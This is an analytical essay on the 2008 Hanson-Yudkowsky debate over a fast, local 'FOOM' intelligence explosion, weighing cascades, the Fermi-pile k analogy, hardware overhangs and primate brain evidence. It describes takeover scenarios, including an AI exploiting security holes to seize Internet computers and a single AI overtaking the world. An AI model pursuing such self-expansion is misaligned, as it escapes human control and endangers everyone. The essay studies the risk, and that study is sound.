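# The 2008 argument for a rapid, local intelligence explosion from cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

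## The 2008 debate and what it was about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) improves its own design, becomes better at designing AI, and uses the gain to improve itself again. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the process would probably take weeks or hours, and that it would happen inside a single project, leaving one AI far more capable than the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson accepted that much of society's intelligence would eventually move into machines and that growth could then become very fast, but he doubted that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else.

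Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog at the time, Overcoming Bias, and most of the argument took place there. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a free e-book, later collected the posts. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had helped found. It published the e-book under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

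Yudkowsky posted an initial statement of his views on 23 June 2008, and Hanson replied the same day. The main exchange ran from November to mid-December and included guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Early in that exchange, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose staff would use their tools to build better tools until they could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

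Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. The clearest change was that twenty fewer people favoured either side. Hanson gave his win little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

Yudkowsky had a practical reason to care about the answer. If one AI can overtake the world before anyone can stop it, what happens next depends on what that AI values, and its builders have to get those values right in advance. He called this the problem of Friendly AI. If many AIs develop side by side, trading with each other and with people, laws, contracts and competition can still partly constrain them. Hanson thought this second outcome was much more likely.

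### From Good in 1965 to a mailing list in 1998

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the basic loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". As Yudkowsky retold it in 2011, an AI smarter than its makers would also be better at programming AI. It could therefore build a smarter AI, or rewrite parts of itself, and the improved version could do the same again. The rounds of this loop can be any length and involve any number of people and firms. A single round could last ten years and occupy half the world's engineers.

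Hanson raised that gap a decade before the blog debate. In September 1998, on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, he asked why an isolated "seed AI" (a program built to redesign itself from a modest start) should find a long stream of easy, large improvements. He read history as evidence against this. In his view, people try the easy big wins first, so later gains are harder even for smarter creatures. He also saw growth as social, with the whole world economy improving together, and thought easy big wins were rare, so that most growth comes from accumulating small ones.

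Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, answered that analogies with past growth were no use because nature contains no intelligence that enhances itself. Evolution optimized humans, whereas a seed AI would optimize itself. He argued that its progress would therefore come in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". If each gain in intelligence yields enough extra efficiency to produce the next, the AI improves rapidly; if not, it stalls until its programmers add hardware or rework the code. He expected a long stall first. As precedents, he cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, and the history of AI, which he saw as a few big successes among a great many failures.

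This answers a slightly different question from the one Hanson asked. If Yudkowsky was right, growth would be jerky, but it could still stall after two or three easy improvements. He partly conceded this when he described the location of the first bottleneck as a guess. The 1998 argument lacked a reason to expect a long run of improvements, and much of what he wrote in 2008 tries to supply one.

### The claim

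Yudkowsky stated the exact thesis at the start of "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December 2008. He wrote that at some point in the development of AI we are likely to see "a fast, local increase in capability", or, in the slang of the debate, "AI go FOOM". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "FOOM" he meant an AI vastly smarter than anything else around, able to deliver in a short time technical advances that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology (machinery built with atomic precision), which the AI might start on by ordering custom proteins over the Internet from a laboratory with a 72-hour turnaround.

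"Local" means that the jump happens within one project or system rather than spreading across an industry or the world economy. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who objected to his scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". The related term "takeoff" concerns speed, not locality. It refers to the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff is very quick, and a soft one takes years or decades. A hard takeoff could in principle happen across the whole AI industry, but a FOOM is a hard takeoff that only one AI goes through.

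The 2011 motion addressed only this point. It stated that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. A person could expect the fastest growth in history and still vote against the motion, as Hanson did.

Hanson put the jump they were debating at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in roughly a week. (Twenty orders of magnitude is closer to sixty-six doublings, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Sixty doublings in a week is about one every two hours and fifty minutes. Yudkowsky did not accept the figure. He expected some number of years of work to bring an AI up to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude (seven to twenty doublings) before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. The estimates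 differ partly because they measured different things. Hanson counted total capacity to do things, something like economic output, starting from an AI much weaker than one person and ending with one that could outmatch all of humanity.

Yudkowsky was also less attached to the week than his opening definition suggests. On 11 December, he wrote in "What I Think, If Not Why" that his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years. He measured time in the steps a processor performs one after another. At two billion cycles a second, a processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. These figures are only four orders of magnitude apart, and he saw no reason for the length of a FOOM to fall within that range. Hanson thought large numbers of this kind did not show how easily an AI would find powerful improvements to its own design.

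The concession on time makes it harder to argue that the event would be local. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after the first of its two years, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the event would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. So "fast" and "local" are separate but related claims. In 2011 both men agreed that, with all other speeds held constant, faster progress by one project makes a local outcome more likely. The slower the FOOM, the more a local outcome depends on secrecy or some other barrier that keeps rivals from catching up.

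### Optimization, and what sets its speed

Yudkowsky described progress in terms of optimization, rather than output or population as an economist would. By optimization he meant any search that hits small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms, for example, would almost certainly not produce anything that can carry a passenger. A car is therefore a very improbable result of random arrangement, and an optimizer's power is its ability to produce such improbable objects. Natural selection produces organisms this way, and human thought produces inventions and plans. He granted that the description is approximate, since neither evolution nor people pursue a consistent set of goals.

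In "Life's Story Continues", posted on 21 November, Yudkowsky broke the speed of any such search into three quantities. *Resources* are what the optimizer can use, such as individuals in a breeding population, or computing power, sensory data and trial runs for an AI. *Efficiency* is how much search the optimizer gets from a given quantity of resources, which depends on how it is built. *Slope* is how many good opportunities lie near the search's current position and how good they are, with more and better opportunities making the slope steeper.

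Yudkowsky's worked example was a species that evolves a better way of getting food from the same land. Its population grows, so more mutations turn up in each generation, and the product of the search has added to the resources for further search. Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution would rise with the logarithm of population, up to a ceiling where the species has already tried all the nearby mutations. On that guess, a tenfold increase in population, from one million to ten million, speeds up evolution by only about a sixth (the logarithms are 6 and 7). He said he was eyeballing the relation and had not done the mathematics.

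Evolution seldom changes its own efficiency, because mutation and selection work in much the same way whatever they produce. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would raise its efficiency directly, and Yudkowsky expected the large effect to come from this.

The scheme's weakness is that nobody had measured any of its three quantities. Hanson told Yudkowsky that if he could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he had better have some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky replied that he was using them only to settle what he considered an easy question, whether the curves happen to fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth, soft takeoff, and not to forecast a doubling time. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that the range is narrow, which Hanson had no reason to accept.

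### Five reasons to expect jumps

In two posts of 24 and 25 November Yudkowsky listed five sources of discontinuity, or reasons why an AI's progress might come in leaps:

- A cascade is a chain in which one improvement makes a different one possible, as farming led by way of trade and debt records to writing.
- A cycle is a repeatable process whose output feeds its own input, like the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, which dies away or grows depending on a tiny difference in how many new fissions each fission sets off.
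- An insight is a piece of abstract knowledge that lowers the cost of solving a whole range of problems, as calculus did for physics.
- Recursion is what happens when an AI takes on the task of redesigning the algorithms it thinks with.
- Magic was his name for whatever a smarter mind would find that we cannot foresee, much as nineteenth-century Victorians could imagine flying machines but not nanotechnology.

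He called the list somewhat ad hoc, and it changed within a week. The post of 1 December keeps the first four items, leaves out magic, and adds roughness and resource overhangs. Roughness means that easy and hard stretches are unevenly spread through the search. A resource overhang is a large stock of some resource that the AI can't use until it finds a way to get access, at which point it can take everything at once.

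Leaving magic out was reasonable. The other items describe ways progress could speed up, and a critic can look for them in biology, economics or the record of AI. Magic is a warning that our imagination is a poor guide to the upper limit. That may well be true, but it only justifies wide error bars and doesn't help us judge whether a FOOM is likely.

### Hanson's side

After trying for some time to get a compact statement of the argument from Yudkowsky, his co-blogger, Hanson wrote one himself in "AI Go Foom". His summary was roughly as follows. A machine can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its hardware, while people can hardly alter their brains, so a machine mind should grow faster than a human one, and faster still as it gets smarter. A system with a higher growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If the advantage is large enough, a single computer could go from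 less than human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky corrected this summary, emphasizing instead that an AI that feeds its ideas back into its own efficiency should follow a curve that is flat below some threshold and goes FOOM above it.

Hanson's position depended on a distinction between a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, meaning the many small parts and pieces of knowledge it accumulates. In "Wrapping Up", he suspected that AIs would get better mostly by gathering content, which developers can sell, share and copy from each other. In that case the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. A local FOOM would need many powerful architectural insights in close succession, available to one team and not to its rivals, and when Hanson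 looked at AI research he saw mostly old concepts in new arrangements.

At Jane Street he told the audience that the scenario had a real chance of happening, that somebody ought to be working on it, and that he was glad Yudkowsky was. But he said the story of a lone genius whose machine conquers the world from a basement was so attractive that he feared people would neglect other upheavals he thought more probable, such as an economy run by software copies of human brains.

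## Cascades and cycles, or how one improvement sets off the next

The first two items on Yudkowsky's list were cascades, which he illustrated with farming, and cycles, which he illustrated with the first nuclear reactor.

### From farming to writing

Farmers stay in one place and do the same work every year. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, argued that this made regular trade possible, that regular trade created debts people had to track, and that debt records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses, which fed cities, and cities could support people who spent their working lives on one subject. He compared this chain to a similar one that he guessed had taken human brains past those of chimpanzees.

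Yudkowsky was less interested than Hanson in farming itself. He granted that it let perhaps a hundred times as many people live, but he doubted that they did a hundred times as much useful thinking, since they had no writing or telephones to share ideas. He suspected that replacing a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about a subject with one full-time specialist was a bigger step than replacing one hunter-gatherer with a hundred farmers. On this view, farming contributed to the growth of knowledge mostly through what it led to.

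He had told the story a little differently in June, in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. In that version, tax collectors took the farmers' excess crops, governments and cities grew up on the proceeds, and people in the cities invented writing. Trade debts played no part. The argument can work with either version, but there probably isn't much historical evidence for the links if they are this easy to rearrange.

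A cascade can look like a jump even if nobody is searching any harder. Suppose a group of people tries a hundred new ideas every year. While only one idea in ten thousand works, they make one advance a century. Then one of those advances opens up a new area where one idea in a hundred works, and they make an advance every year. Progress is now a hundred times faster, although they are trying no more ideas than before. Yudkowsky compared this to walking at a constant rate and finding that we "fell up the stairs". In his terms, the group's resources and efficiency have stayed the same and the slope has become steeper.

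Yudkowsky interpreted the early history of life in the same way. The first cells kept useful chemicals together inside a boundary, so the chemicals that did the work also got the benefit, which made division of labour worthwhile. Cells may also have made possible the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins. Much later, nerve cells let one side of a body signal to the other, which may have allowed large animals to move about. He noted that progress can even accelerate exponentially if each new piece of knowledge brings more improvements within reach.

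All this seems right, but it is only weak support for a FOOM. Several thousand years passed between the first farms and the first writing, and the steps in between involved many peoples who learned from one another. The change was fast compared with what came before, but it was neither fast on a human scale nor local. A FOOM would need a cascade whose steps a single AI could take one after another, without waiting for the rest of the world.

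Cascades are also much easier to find afterwards than in advance. If different developments had followed farming, a historian could have traced those back to it too. Yudkowsky admitted that predicting what will cascade looked very difficult. He had only one example for the range of ability that matters most here, from primate to human, and it came from evolution, which works very differently from human thought.

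### Hanson's test against the record

Hanson had already tried to test a related idea in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", his reply of 23 June. Yudkowsky had written that most innovations don't change how innovation happens, but that a few do, such as sex in biology and science in human history, and everything goes faster afterward. These were called "meta-level" changes in the debate.

Hanson read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how deep they go. New kinds of optimizer rank highest: natural selection, then human brains with culture, and eventually a full AI. Improvements to how an existing optimizer works, such as cells, sex, writing and science, come second, and ordinary inventions come last. If the ranking is right, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture arrived. The next largest speedups should have come with cells and sex in biology, and with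 writing and science in human history.

Hanson first checked the ranking against the fossil record, using five major events from one published list: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like chains of simple cells (3.5), single cells with a nucleus (1.8), the first of these to reproduce sexually (1.1) and many-celled animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five, presumably cells and sex, belong to the second rank, and none belongs to the first. The arrival of human culture is far less noticeable than any of them. He admitted that the fossil record is poor and concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

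The list may not support even that claim. It gives the dates when new kinds of organism appeared but no growth rates, so it doesn't show whether anything sped up afterwards.

Human history is a better test. In Hanson's account, the last three strong transitions were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each seems to have raised the growth rate by a similar factor. On Yudkowsky's ranking, the first should have been much stronger than the other two. The causes don't fit well either. Writing appeared at very roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to help farmers. Hanson thought a more plausible cause of farming was that people had slowly learned enough about managing plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific ways of thinking had arisen in many times and places without achieving much by themselves. He guessed that industry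 needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

Yudkowsky first responded that Hanson had read too much into him, and said that farming hadn't crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. Hanson then asked why, if past speedups didn't come from changes to the process of innovation, anyone should worry that a future change of that kind will cause one.

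Yudkowsky answered more fully in November, in "Observing Optimization", where he argued that growth figures measure the wrong thing. They count copies, such as people or tonnes of grain, whereas he wanted to know how quickly new and better designs appear. His example was a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy a day. It will displace the old kind. But if the supply of rabbits is fixed, the land can feed about 9% fewer wolves, so a biologist who only counted wolves would record a decline. A better weapon might likewise spread everywhere without increasing the population.

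He ran into the same difficulty with sexual reproduction. He expected it to increase how quickly new adaptations replace old ones and how much genetic information a species can maintain against mutation. But he couldn't say whether the fossil record should contain more new species or fewer, since sex also mixes genes across a population, which helps keep it a single species.

In another reply, a commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a later discussion thread on Hanson's post, suggested that the deeper a change lies in the process of innovation, the longer its effects take to show up. An invention that raises output by 10% makes a difference immediately. A change that lifts yearly growth from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about a century to make the same difference, and one that only gradually raises the growth rate takes longer still. An economist who looked for a bend in the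 growth curve when writing appeared could therefore miss a large effect.

Both replies are reasonable, but if growth figures can't reveal changes to the process of innovation, they can't support Yudkowsky's argument either. A delay of unknown length can protect almost any theory from contrary evidence unless someone fixes the length beforehand. The delay is also hard to reconcile with a FOOM, because it suggests that the deepest changes an AI makes to itself would take the longest to produce results, at least when we count in rounds of improvement.

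Hanson's numbers also have problems. He said that growth rates rose by two orders of magnitude with farming. Michael Vassar, a reader of the blog, called the population estimates behind this claim "basically worthless", pointing out that experts had recently revised the population of the Americas before Columbus from a few million to between ten and a hundred million. Hanson answered that even a factor of three would matter little against a hundredfold change. That is a fair answer for a single error of that size, but errors at both ends of a growth calculation could add up to more.

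Yudkowsky and Hanson eventually moved somewhat closer. Yudkowsky denied ever claiming that an innovation's impact depends simply on how "meta" it is. He wrote that changes to the process are rare because evolution keeps only what helps within a generation or two, so most of the record consists of ordinary innovations that make others possible. Hanson agreed that an innovation's importance depends on many things besides how meta it is. Hanson's objection still holds against using history as direct evidence for the power of meta-level change. By then, Yudkowsky had retreated to a weaker use of history, as an example of what happens without self-redesign, to be compared with what an AI could do.

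### Fermi's pile and the meaning of k

A cycle is more regular than a cascade, and it is less obvious why a cycle should produce jumps. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the "pile", a nuclear reactor that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these go on to split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one splitting that cause another. If k is 0.9, a hundred splittings lead to 90, then 81, and the chain dies out, whereas if k is 1.1, they lead to 110, then 121, and the chain grows. Fermi's team could raise k by adding layers to the pile, since fewer neutrons escape from a larger one, and lower it by inserting strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

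On 2 December the team pulled out the last cadmium strip in stages. After each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had said it would. A few stray neutrons are always present, and each starts a chain. While k is below 1 every chain dies out, but the chains last longer as k approaches 1, so the count settles at a higher level. In the afternoon they pulled the strip out another twelve inches, and this time the count kept climbing. *The Curve is Exponential*, part of a 1946 history by Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell, describes Fermi closing his slide rule and announcing that the reaction was self-sustaining.

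Yudkowsky gave k as 1.0006, with the neutron intensity doubling every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes. Each generation of neutrons is then only 0.06% larger than the last, so doubling takes about 1,155 generations (ln 2 divided by ln 1.0006). At two minutes per doubling, one generation takes about a tenth of a second. The fourteen doublings in twenty-eight minutes multiply the intensity by about 16,000.

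Sources disagree about the twenty-eight minutes. Allardice and Trapnell had the reaction running from 3:25 p.m. to 3:53. But in *The First Reactor* (1982), the U.S. Department of Energy added a footnote giving 3:36 as the accepted official start time. That leaves seventeen minutes, or eight and a half doublings, for growth by a factor of only about 360. UChicago News's *first nuclear reactor explained* instead gives twenty-eight minutes as the time it took to achieve the reaction. The arithmetic of a single doubling is the same in all these accounts.

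Yudkowsky argued that a pile with a k of 0.9994 would behave enormously differently from one with a k of 1.0006, although the two piles would be nearly identical. The table gives the approximate number of neutrons in the latest generation, assuming that one stray neutron enters each pile per generation and that each generation lasts a tenth of a second.

| Time since the start | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 |
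|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 830 | 1,670 |
| 10 minutes | 1,610 | 51,700 |
| 28 minutes | 1,670 | 27 million |

After two minutes, the piles differ only by a factor of two, and an observer might easily think they were behaving the same way. After twenty-eight minutes, one has levelled off and the other is 16,000 times more active. A small difference in k therefore has a very large effect, but only after many generations.

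Fermi had time to watch because some neutrons are delayed. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom at once, but in uranium about one in 150 comes later, from unstable fragments, after an average of around 13 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons, the delay is nearly a tenth of a second, which is most of the length of a generation. The rest is the roughly one thousandth of a second a neutron needs to slow down in graphite and strike another atom. If every neutron had come out immediately and k had still been 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every second or slightly more, which is over 1,400 doublings in twenty-eight minutes.

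*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the U.S. Government's official history of the bomb project, published in 1945, also attributed the slow rise to delayed neutrons. It reported that with a control rod one centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. With every absorber out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled in two minutes. Four hours is 120 times longer, so the margin above 1 must have been about 120 times smaller, which puts k at around 1.000005. The pile was past the threshold in both cases.

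The pile also needed the delayed neutrons to reach the threshold. Without the one neutron in 150 that came late, its k would have been about 0.994 and the chain reaction would have died out. Because the neutrons released immediately couldn't sustain the reaction by themselves, it could grow only at the pace of the delayed ones. Once k passes about 1.007, the immediate neutrons are enough, and the intensity doubles in a small fraction of a second, as it does in nuclear weapons.

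Growth continues only if k is above 1, and its speed depends on the length of a cycle and how far k is above 1. When k is only slightly above 1, the doubling time is roughly 0.69 times the cycle time, divided by k − 1. In an AI project where one improvement leads on average to 1.1 more (k = 1.1), progress doubles in about seven months if a round of improvement takes a month, and in about seven hours if a round takes an hour. If a round takes a month and k is only 1.0006, as it was in Fermi's pile, doubling takes 96 years. All three projects are past the threshold, but only the one with hour-long rounds would look anything like a FOOM.

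AI research could easily have an equivalent of delayed neutrons. An AI might edit its code in minutes but need weeks to test a new training method, or years to get a better chip. If its k is above 1 only when we include the improvements that depend on these slow steps, the process will continue, but slowly. A FOOM needs the fast steps to sustain the chain by themselves. The threshold at k = 1 therefore supports the idea that self-improvement can suddenly go from stalling to continuing, but gives much less support to the idea that it will then take only weeks or hours.

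### How far the comparison holds

Yudkowsky warned that anyone who had assumed layer 57 would behave much like layer 56 could have caused a disaster in Chicago. Fermi avoided this by calculation, but he relied heavily on measurements, and his earlier predictions had been off. According to the U.S. Government report, tests on separate samples of the structure had led the team to underestimate k, and the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The team avoided disaster because they measured the neutron activity every day as they built, which let them predict the critical layer. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity at its centre, plotted the result against the number of layers, and extended the line to see where it would reach zero.

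Nobody in 2008 had an instrument like this for AI, and neither side had a calculation like Fermi's. A reader called Tyrrell complained that Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, with an established body of theory and a definite prediction, while Yudkowsky was more like someone telling Fermi that theories can be wrong. Another reader replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism whose predictions he could check, whereas Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events. That seems a fair description of Hanson's theory, but the same reader added that Yudkowsky hadn't produced a numerical model either. The pile shows that some processes have thresholds, but it doesn't show whether AI research has one or where it would be.

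Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Neutrons are all alike, so they can repeat the same event indefinitely. An AI can't improve the same line of code in the same way twice and has to find a new improvement each time, so he didn't expect smooth growth at a calculable rate. He thought we could still ignore the details and ask what the AI's multiplication factor is on average.

Even the average is harder to define than he allowed, because improvements come in different sizes. Suppose each improvement leads to two more, each worth a third as much. The number of improvements doubles every round, so counting them gives a k of 2. But their total value shrinks by a third every round, and all the later rounds together are worth only twice the first improvement. A useful k therefore has to include the value of improvements as well as their number. For growth to keep accelerating, k also has to stay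 above 1 as the easy improvements run out. Fermi didn't face this problem because he had several tonnes of uranium and ran the reaction for only half an hour.

Yudkowsky also complained in the post that economists study repeatable production and mostly treat new discoveries as coming from outside their models. He asked readers to correct him if this was a parody. Hanson and a reader called Jon pointed him to endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which the rate of innovation depends on conditions inside the economy, such as research spending. Hanson particularly recommended Martin Weitzman's paper "Recombinant Growth" (1998), which treats new ideas as combinations of old ones and so comes close to a mathematical model of a cascade. Yudkowsky soon retracted the complaint, saying that they had answered his challenge and that he was reading the papers.

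This weakened Yudkowsky's claim that an account of self-improving AI must bring in concepts from outside economics, but it didn't settle the matter. One reader objected that, unlike Fermi's model, no growth model described the mechanism of discovery well enough to locate a threshold. Hanson agreed that the models were far less precise than nuclear physics, but thought they were at least as well constrained by evidence as Yudkowsky's theories. The reader agreed with that comparison.

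### Sudden gains in hardware

Adding uranium to a nuclear pile raises k, the average number of fissions that each fission causes, without changing how any neutron behaves. Yudkowsky thought that adding hardware might similarly help an AI's improvements lead to further improvements. In "Hard Takeoff", a post of 2 December 2008 that is also in his e-book with Hanson, he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then learns to find security holes in other software and takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet. It could also grow legally by renting computers, if it found work in such demand that half of them could earn the rent for all.

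Yudkowsky expected the extra hardware to help in two ways. First, the AI would make progress faster. He guessed that an AI of middling design might progress only ten times as fast with 10,000 times as much computing power, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Second, every later improvement to the code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it would have a larger effect and be more likely to lead to further improvements. This could take the AI past k = 1. He didn't expect extra hardware to have this effect on a program with no intelligence to speed up. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc, a large hand-written database of common-sense knowledge, on a computer the size of the Moon.

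A FOOM would have to come mostly from the second effect, a rise in k, because five years is far too slow for one. This effect is also less certain than the first. Running the same search faster shortens the cycle, but doesn't by itself change how many further improvements each improvement leads to. For k to rise, the extra hardware has to let the AI find improvements it couldn't have found before, for instance by running larger experiments or considering more possibilities together. That could well happen, but it is an assumption behind the comparison with uranium.

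Yudkowsky also described a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that already exists but that nobody yet knows how to use for thinking. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so a processor of the time was about twenty million times faster at doing one thing after another. The brain makes up for this by doing many things at once. He suspected that much of this parallel activity is looking up stored results, and that a well-designed program could do without it. If so, the first AI to think well might think far faster than any person from the day it started running. In terms of the pile, each cycle would suddenly become much shorter. Experimental data that scientists have never fully exploited could be another overhang.

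These arguments have lost much of their force since 2008, when one could picture the first serious AI running on a modest cluster in an obscure laboratory. The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 already train and run on the largest clusters ever built, so they have no way to seize 10,000 times more computing power. A project that holds 1% of the world's suitable computing power, for example, would have a hundred times as much if it took all the rest. Yudkowsky's guess that a 10,000-fold increase would make progress ten times faster amounts to saying that the speed of progress grows with the fourth root of computing power. On that basis, a hundredfold increase would make the project about three times faster, and a project that started with 10% would speed up by less than a factor of two. Ordinary home and office computers wouldn't add much, because large models need fast memory and fast connections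 between chips.

Faster chips haven't produced a single jump either. AI developers have used them all along, including in systems that were still poor at research, so the benefit has come gradually as the systems improved. Sudden gains are still possible, because a much better algorithm would make an existing cluster behave like a larger one, and the hardware that trains a model can afterwards run many copies of it. But the first gain would come from a discovery about software, and in the second case the developers already own the machines and are trying to get as much as they can out of them.

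In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", posted the day after "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky allowed for an AI that its researchers push forward fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability, because it can't handle redesigning itself. He supposed that a hundred times more hardware wouldn't set off a FOOM, because the AI either scales badly or is "already using huge amounts of available hardware". He considered this less likely than a mind weaker than its programmers passing k = 1 and then improving rapidly, and he said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. The hardware part of the scenario fits the AI of 2025 and 2026 quite well. Developers can still build more data centres, but these take a year or more to finish, so the extra hardware arrives gradually, like Fermi's delayed neutrons, rather than all at once.

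## What the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows

Yudkowsky relied heavily on his one example of a cascade, the evolution from ape to human. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and only humans have since landed on the Moon.

He drew two inferences from this gap. The first is that general intelligence may have a threshold, so that a few last changes can turn an unimpressive mind into a very powerful one. If so, an AI might suddenly become much more capable in the same way. The second is that brains did not become harder for natural selection to improve as they got better, at least up to the human level. If so, a self-improving AI has less reason to get stuck below human ability. Either inference could be true without the other, since steady returns don't require a threshold, and a mind that crossed one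 could still find further progress very hard.

### What Yudkowsky inferred in 2008

Yudkowsky's post of 2 December 2008 gives three observations in favour of a threshold: humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, their brains have much the same gross anatomy, and human artifacts became more sophisticated rather suddenly a few tens of thousands of years ago, when the Cro-Magnons appeared. He compared the result to a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. But he wrote that the evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because several million years is enough time for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap might be the sum of a long cascade.

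He had guessed at that cascade a week earlier, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Chimpanzees already have to predict what other chimpanzees will do. He supposed that in the human line this led to better models of oneself, which supported recursion (here, the nesting of one thought inside another), which made language possible. In his account, language then led to politics, where outwitting others was an advantage, and people came to prefer witty mates. He ended the list with "or something" and admitted that fossils don't show what happened in what order.

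Yudkowsky also saw a problem with the last gear. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once, so it can't build a machine around a missing part and then add the part. Something else must have made the final changes so valuable. One candidate was reflection, a brain's ability to model or control itself. Another was a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, which would let people get more out of the brains they already had. If curiosity was the cause, he expected AI to make no similar jump, but to be effective at an earlier stage than human evolution would suggest.

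Yudkowsky's second inference was that a mind can reach human intelligence without exponentially more hardware, provided its software improves at least as well as natural selection improved the brain's. By his figures, a human's brain is three times as large as that of a standard primate our size, and the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain, important for planning) is six times as large. Evolution took about five million years to produce this difference. Brains evidently didn't need the tenfold or hundredfold increases in computing power that many simple search programs need for each modest gain in performance.

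He added that four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human, even though a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and that sixty squirrels can't do the work of one chimpanzee. A thousand scientists who have between them read all the papers in a field still have to communicate in words, whereas a single mind that had read them all could connect their contents directly. He therefore thought that giving one AI more hardware could have much larger effects than farming had by increasing the human population.

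*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates the point with a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "The World". More than fifty thousand people took part online at least once, about five thousand voted on a typical move, and a handful of young chess stars coordinated them. Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves, although his opponents together had thousands of times as many synapses. But Yudkowsky granted that the team played far better than its best members could have alone, and many of the voters had little to contribute. Groups do gain from numbers, though inefficiently, and such gains may account for a large part of the human lead over chimpanzees.

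### Checking the biology

Brain volume is a rough measure, because neurons are packed more densely in some animals than in others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. In 2009 they put the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Her estimate for a chimpanzee is about 28 billion, with about 6 billion in the cortex. Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which is close to Yudkowsky's ratio. In number of neurons, at least, the human brain is about what one would expect of an ordinary primate brain scaled up to that size.

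Comparing chimpanzees with rhesus monkeys makes it harder to explain the gap between chimpanzees and humans by brain size alone. A rhesus monkey has around 6 billion neurons, so the increase from rhesus to chimpanzee was proportionally at least as large as the increase from chimpanzee to human. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later blog essay on the dispute, treats both as roughly a quadrupling and remarks that the first was "pretty boring", while the second let a species conquer the world. Either something besides size made the difference, or the same proportional increase has very different effects depending on the starting size.

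Yudkowsky thought the difference between chimpanzee and human intelligence was mostly software rather than brain size. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging our ancestors' brains fourfold after the split from chimpanzees had been enough to produce human intelligence, evolution would have needed much less time. He noted that brain size also explains little of the variation in intelligence among living people. Its correlation with IQ is only about 0.3, some of which may reflect childhood nutrition or disease. The mathematician John von Neumann was many times more productive than an average scientist, apparently without a brain even twice the average size.

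The sixfold figure for the prefrontal cortex is more doubtful. If the whole brain is three times as large and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large, its share of the brain must have doubled. Katerina Semendeferi and her colleagues reported in 2002 that the frontal lobes take up about the same share of the cortex in humans as in other great apes. Herculano-Houzel's group found in 2016 that about 8% of cortical neurons are prefrontal, in humans and other primates alike. But in 2018 Chad Donahue and his colleagues compared brain scans and found that the prefrontal share of grey matter was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and that the prefrontal share of white matter, which connects brain regions, was up to 1.7 times as large. The researchers disagree partly because they draw the prefrontal cortex's boundary differently.

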